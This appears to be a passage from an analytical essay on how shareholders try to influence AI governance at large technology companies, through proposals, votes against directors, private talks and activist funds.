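A proposal that reaches the ballot usually gets a written answer from the board, even if very few shareholders vote for it. Two proposals at Alphabet also led to small disclosures. According to SHARE, the company first explained how its directors divide oversight of AI when it replied to the 2026 proposal. It said that the full board shares the work with three committees. Alphabet also published a supplement to its proxy statement describing its water commitments, in response to a proposal that won 1.5% of the vote.

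The firmest promise that a filer obtained from any of the five companies concerned shareholders' proposal rights, not AI. Microsoft committed to preserve those rights through 2027 in a settlement with the National Legal and Policy Center, which had filed a proposal on the subject (Mr. CorpGov, 2026, *Shareholder Proposals Concerning... Shareholder Proposals*). The commitment only required Microsoft to continue what it was already doing.

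#### Changes the filers didn't want

In June 2024 Alphabet's shareholders voted on three AI proposals, one of which would have put AI oversight in the audit committee's charter. EdenTree, a British investment manager, supported an earlier version of the charter proposal because it would "codify AI oversight already being performed by the audit committee", according to its entry in PRI's database. Eight months after the vote, Google dropped its pledge on weapons and surveillance. Investors behind a later proposal complain in an ImpactAlpha article, *Google's business is now dependent on AI*, that Google replaced a "red line" with a discretionary framework.

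Google could have dropped the pledge even if Alphabet had adopted the charter change. But a committee with a formal duty to review AI policy might have had to discuss the decision first, and shareholders could then have held its members responsible. The votes did not visibly restrain the company on a decision that mattered a great deal to the filers.

The Deccan Herald column *Alphabet's AI critics are asking the wrong questions* calls such proposals closer to "performative activism" than to an effort at meaningful change, because filers let the company commission its own report instead of a regulator or an independent researcher. Shareholders can't commission a regulator, but the criticism is fair for the training data proposals, since an unaudited report may leave out whatever is embarrassing. It applies less to the 2026 misinformation proposal, which asked for a third-party assessment,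 although Alphabet would still have chosen the assessor. The column also objects that the National Legal and Policy Center filed similar proposals at several companies, but using the same wording makes it easier to compare the companies' answers.

Climate campaigners have used this method for longer. Insurance Journal (2026) quotes a Canadian group that tested whether investors could hold banks and large emitters to their voluntary net-zero promises. The group concluded that the approach "only works at the margins" without broader legal and regulatory action. AI filers are trying to hold companies to similar voluntary promises, generally with less support.

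### Research on close votes

Comparing companies that passed proposals with companies that did not would be misleading, because shareholders tend to pass proposals at companies that are badly run or already under pressure, and these would probably have changed anyway. Cuñat, Giné and Guadalupe therefore compared companies where governance proposals narrowly passed with companies where they narrowly failed. These companies should be much alike, because luck largely decides whether a proposal gets 50.5% or 49.5% of the vote. Investors can't predict such a close result, so the share price should move when they learn it.

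Besides the 1.3% rise in the share price when a proposal passed, McRitchie cites their estimate that each provision a company adopted added about 2.8% to its value. Most of these votes were advisory. If the price rise reflected only a greater chance of adoption, the two figures imply how much greater it was:

1.3% ÷ 2.8% = 46%

On that reading, a narrow win made a company about 46 percentage points more likely to adopt the change than a narrow defeat would have.

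This result should not be applied to an AI proposal with 10% support. The method measures the effect of crossing the 50% line, where a proposal goes from failing to passing, so it doesn't measure the effect of a rise from 9% to 11%. The researchers also studied governance rules, such as annual elections for all directors, which a board either adopts or doesn't, but a board can agree to a report on AI and then publish one with no useful information. Finally, they measured the company's value, and a company's shares might fall even if it protected the public by holding back a dangerous model.

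Researchers could use the same method at the lower thresholds for filing a proposal again, such as the 15% needed after a second vote. If companies disclosed more in the years after votes just above the threshold than after votes just below it, that would suggest that shareholders' ability to refile affects disclosure. There are too few AI proposals to test this on them alone, but there may be enough environmental and social proposals combined.

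McRitchie also cites proxy access, the right of long-standing shareholders to put their own board candidates on the company's ballot. It spread from 6 companies to about 800 after a campaign of shareholder proposals, and a study by SEC staff found that share prices rose 0.53% when the campaign was announced. Its spread shows that proposals can change practice across a market. But proxy access proposals often won majorities, and companies could copy a standard rule from one another.

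### Voting against directors

Investors can vote against a director without filing anything, so they will still be able to do so even if the SEC abolishes Rule 14a-8. In April 2026 SOC Investment Group, Oxfam America and three other groups urged Amazon's shareholders to vote against four directors over the proposals the company had excluded. The directors were Jonathan Rubinstein, Andrew Ng, Patricia Stonesifer and Jamie Gorelick, according to Bloomberg Government's *Amazon Investors Call For Director Removals Over Proposals* (2026).

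Directors at technology companies received 94.3% support on average, according to Cooley. None of the four fell below 90%, so the campaign can't have lowered their support by more than a few points. A vote against a director is also an imprecise way to express a view on AI. Removing Ng, for example, would have taken AI expertise off the board.

Opposition is much higher when founders' votes are excluded. TechGraph's *Alphabet Shareholders Reject All 13 Proposals, Re-elect Entire Board* reports that Larry Page received 10.12 billion votes for and 2.38 billion against at Alphabet's 2025 meeting. If every Class B share supported Page, and there were about as many of those shares as in 2026, about 57% of the votes from other shares were against him. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, received only 149 million votes against, or under 4% of the votes from other shares. Anger about AI is unlikely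 to explain the vote against Page, since Pichai runs the company and drew so little opposition.

At Meta in 2026, 6.4% of all votes went against Mark Zuckerberg, based on results reported by corpgov. That is about a fifth of the votes he does not control. About 55% of the votes he does not control went against John Elkann, who had missed too many meetings. Outside investors were therefore much more willing to vote against a director for poor attendance than to oppose the person who decides what Meta builds.

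Investors can win votes against directors over shareholder rights. Several Texas companies changed their bylaws in 2025, among other things to stop small shareholders from suing on the company's behalf. According to Westcott, 57% of the vote then went against the director responsible at Service Corp International, and 39% against the one at Southwest Airlines. Campaigns on social and environmental issues won much less support. Directors at four utilities accused of retreating from climate commitments, partly to supply data centres, won between 89% and 98% of the vote.

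A director who loses an election may be able to stay if the board allows it. In 2026, proposals to make defeated directors leave within nine months won only 14.8% of the vote on average. But few directors want to be known for losing an election, so a board has some reason to act before opposition reaches 50%. A campaign over AI would need far more support than the one at Amazon to make directors worry about losing.

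### Private talks

Before its 2026 annual meeting, Meta met with more than 50 shareholders who together held 40% of its shares. Quartr lists AI among the main topics. A group that size could hardly hold 40% without some of the largest index managers, so at least one of them probably had a chance to raise AI with the company. Meta has not said what the shareholders asked for or whether it changed anything as a result.

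Unlike proposals, private talks let an investor ask follow-up questions and let an executive discuss a weakness that the company wouldn't print in a proxy statement. But outsiders can't tell whether a manager pressed Meta hard about model safety or only listened. Westcott reports that filers, too, are moving from proposals to private talks, a shift that As You Sow attributes to changes in SEC guidance and growing political conflict over social and environmental causes. If this continues, the number of proposals will become a poorer measure of how much investors care about AI.

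Investors have the most influence in private talks when they can threaten public action. Activist hedge funds, which buy a stake in a company to change it, can threaten to replace directors. In 2026 the fund Starboard Value urged TripAdvisor to use AI faster to cut costs and improve its margins. TripAdvisor settled by giving Starboard four of its ten board seats. Irenic Capital made similar demands of Snap, which announced in April that it would cut 16% of its full-time staff and use more AI. Snap's publicly traded shares carry no votes, so Irenic could not have threatened to replace its directors, and Snap may have made the cuts for its own reasons.

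Starboard asked for changes that it expected to raise profits, which made it easier to win other investors' support. An index manager that wanted more caution might be asking companies to accept lower profits, and as a passive investor it couldn't demand board seats.
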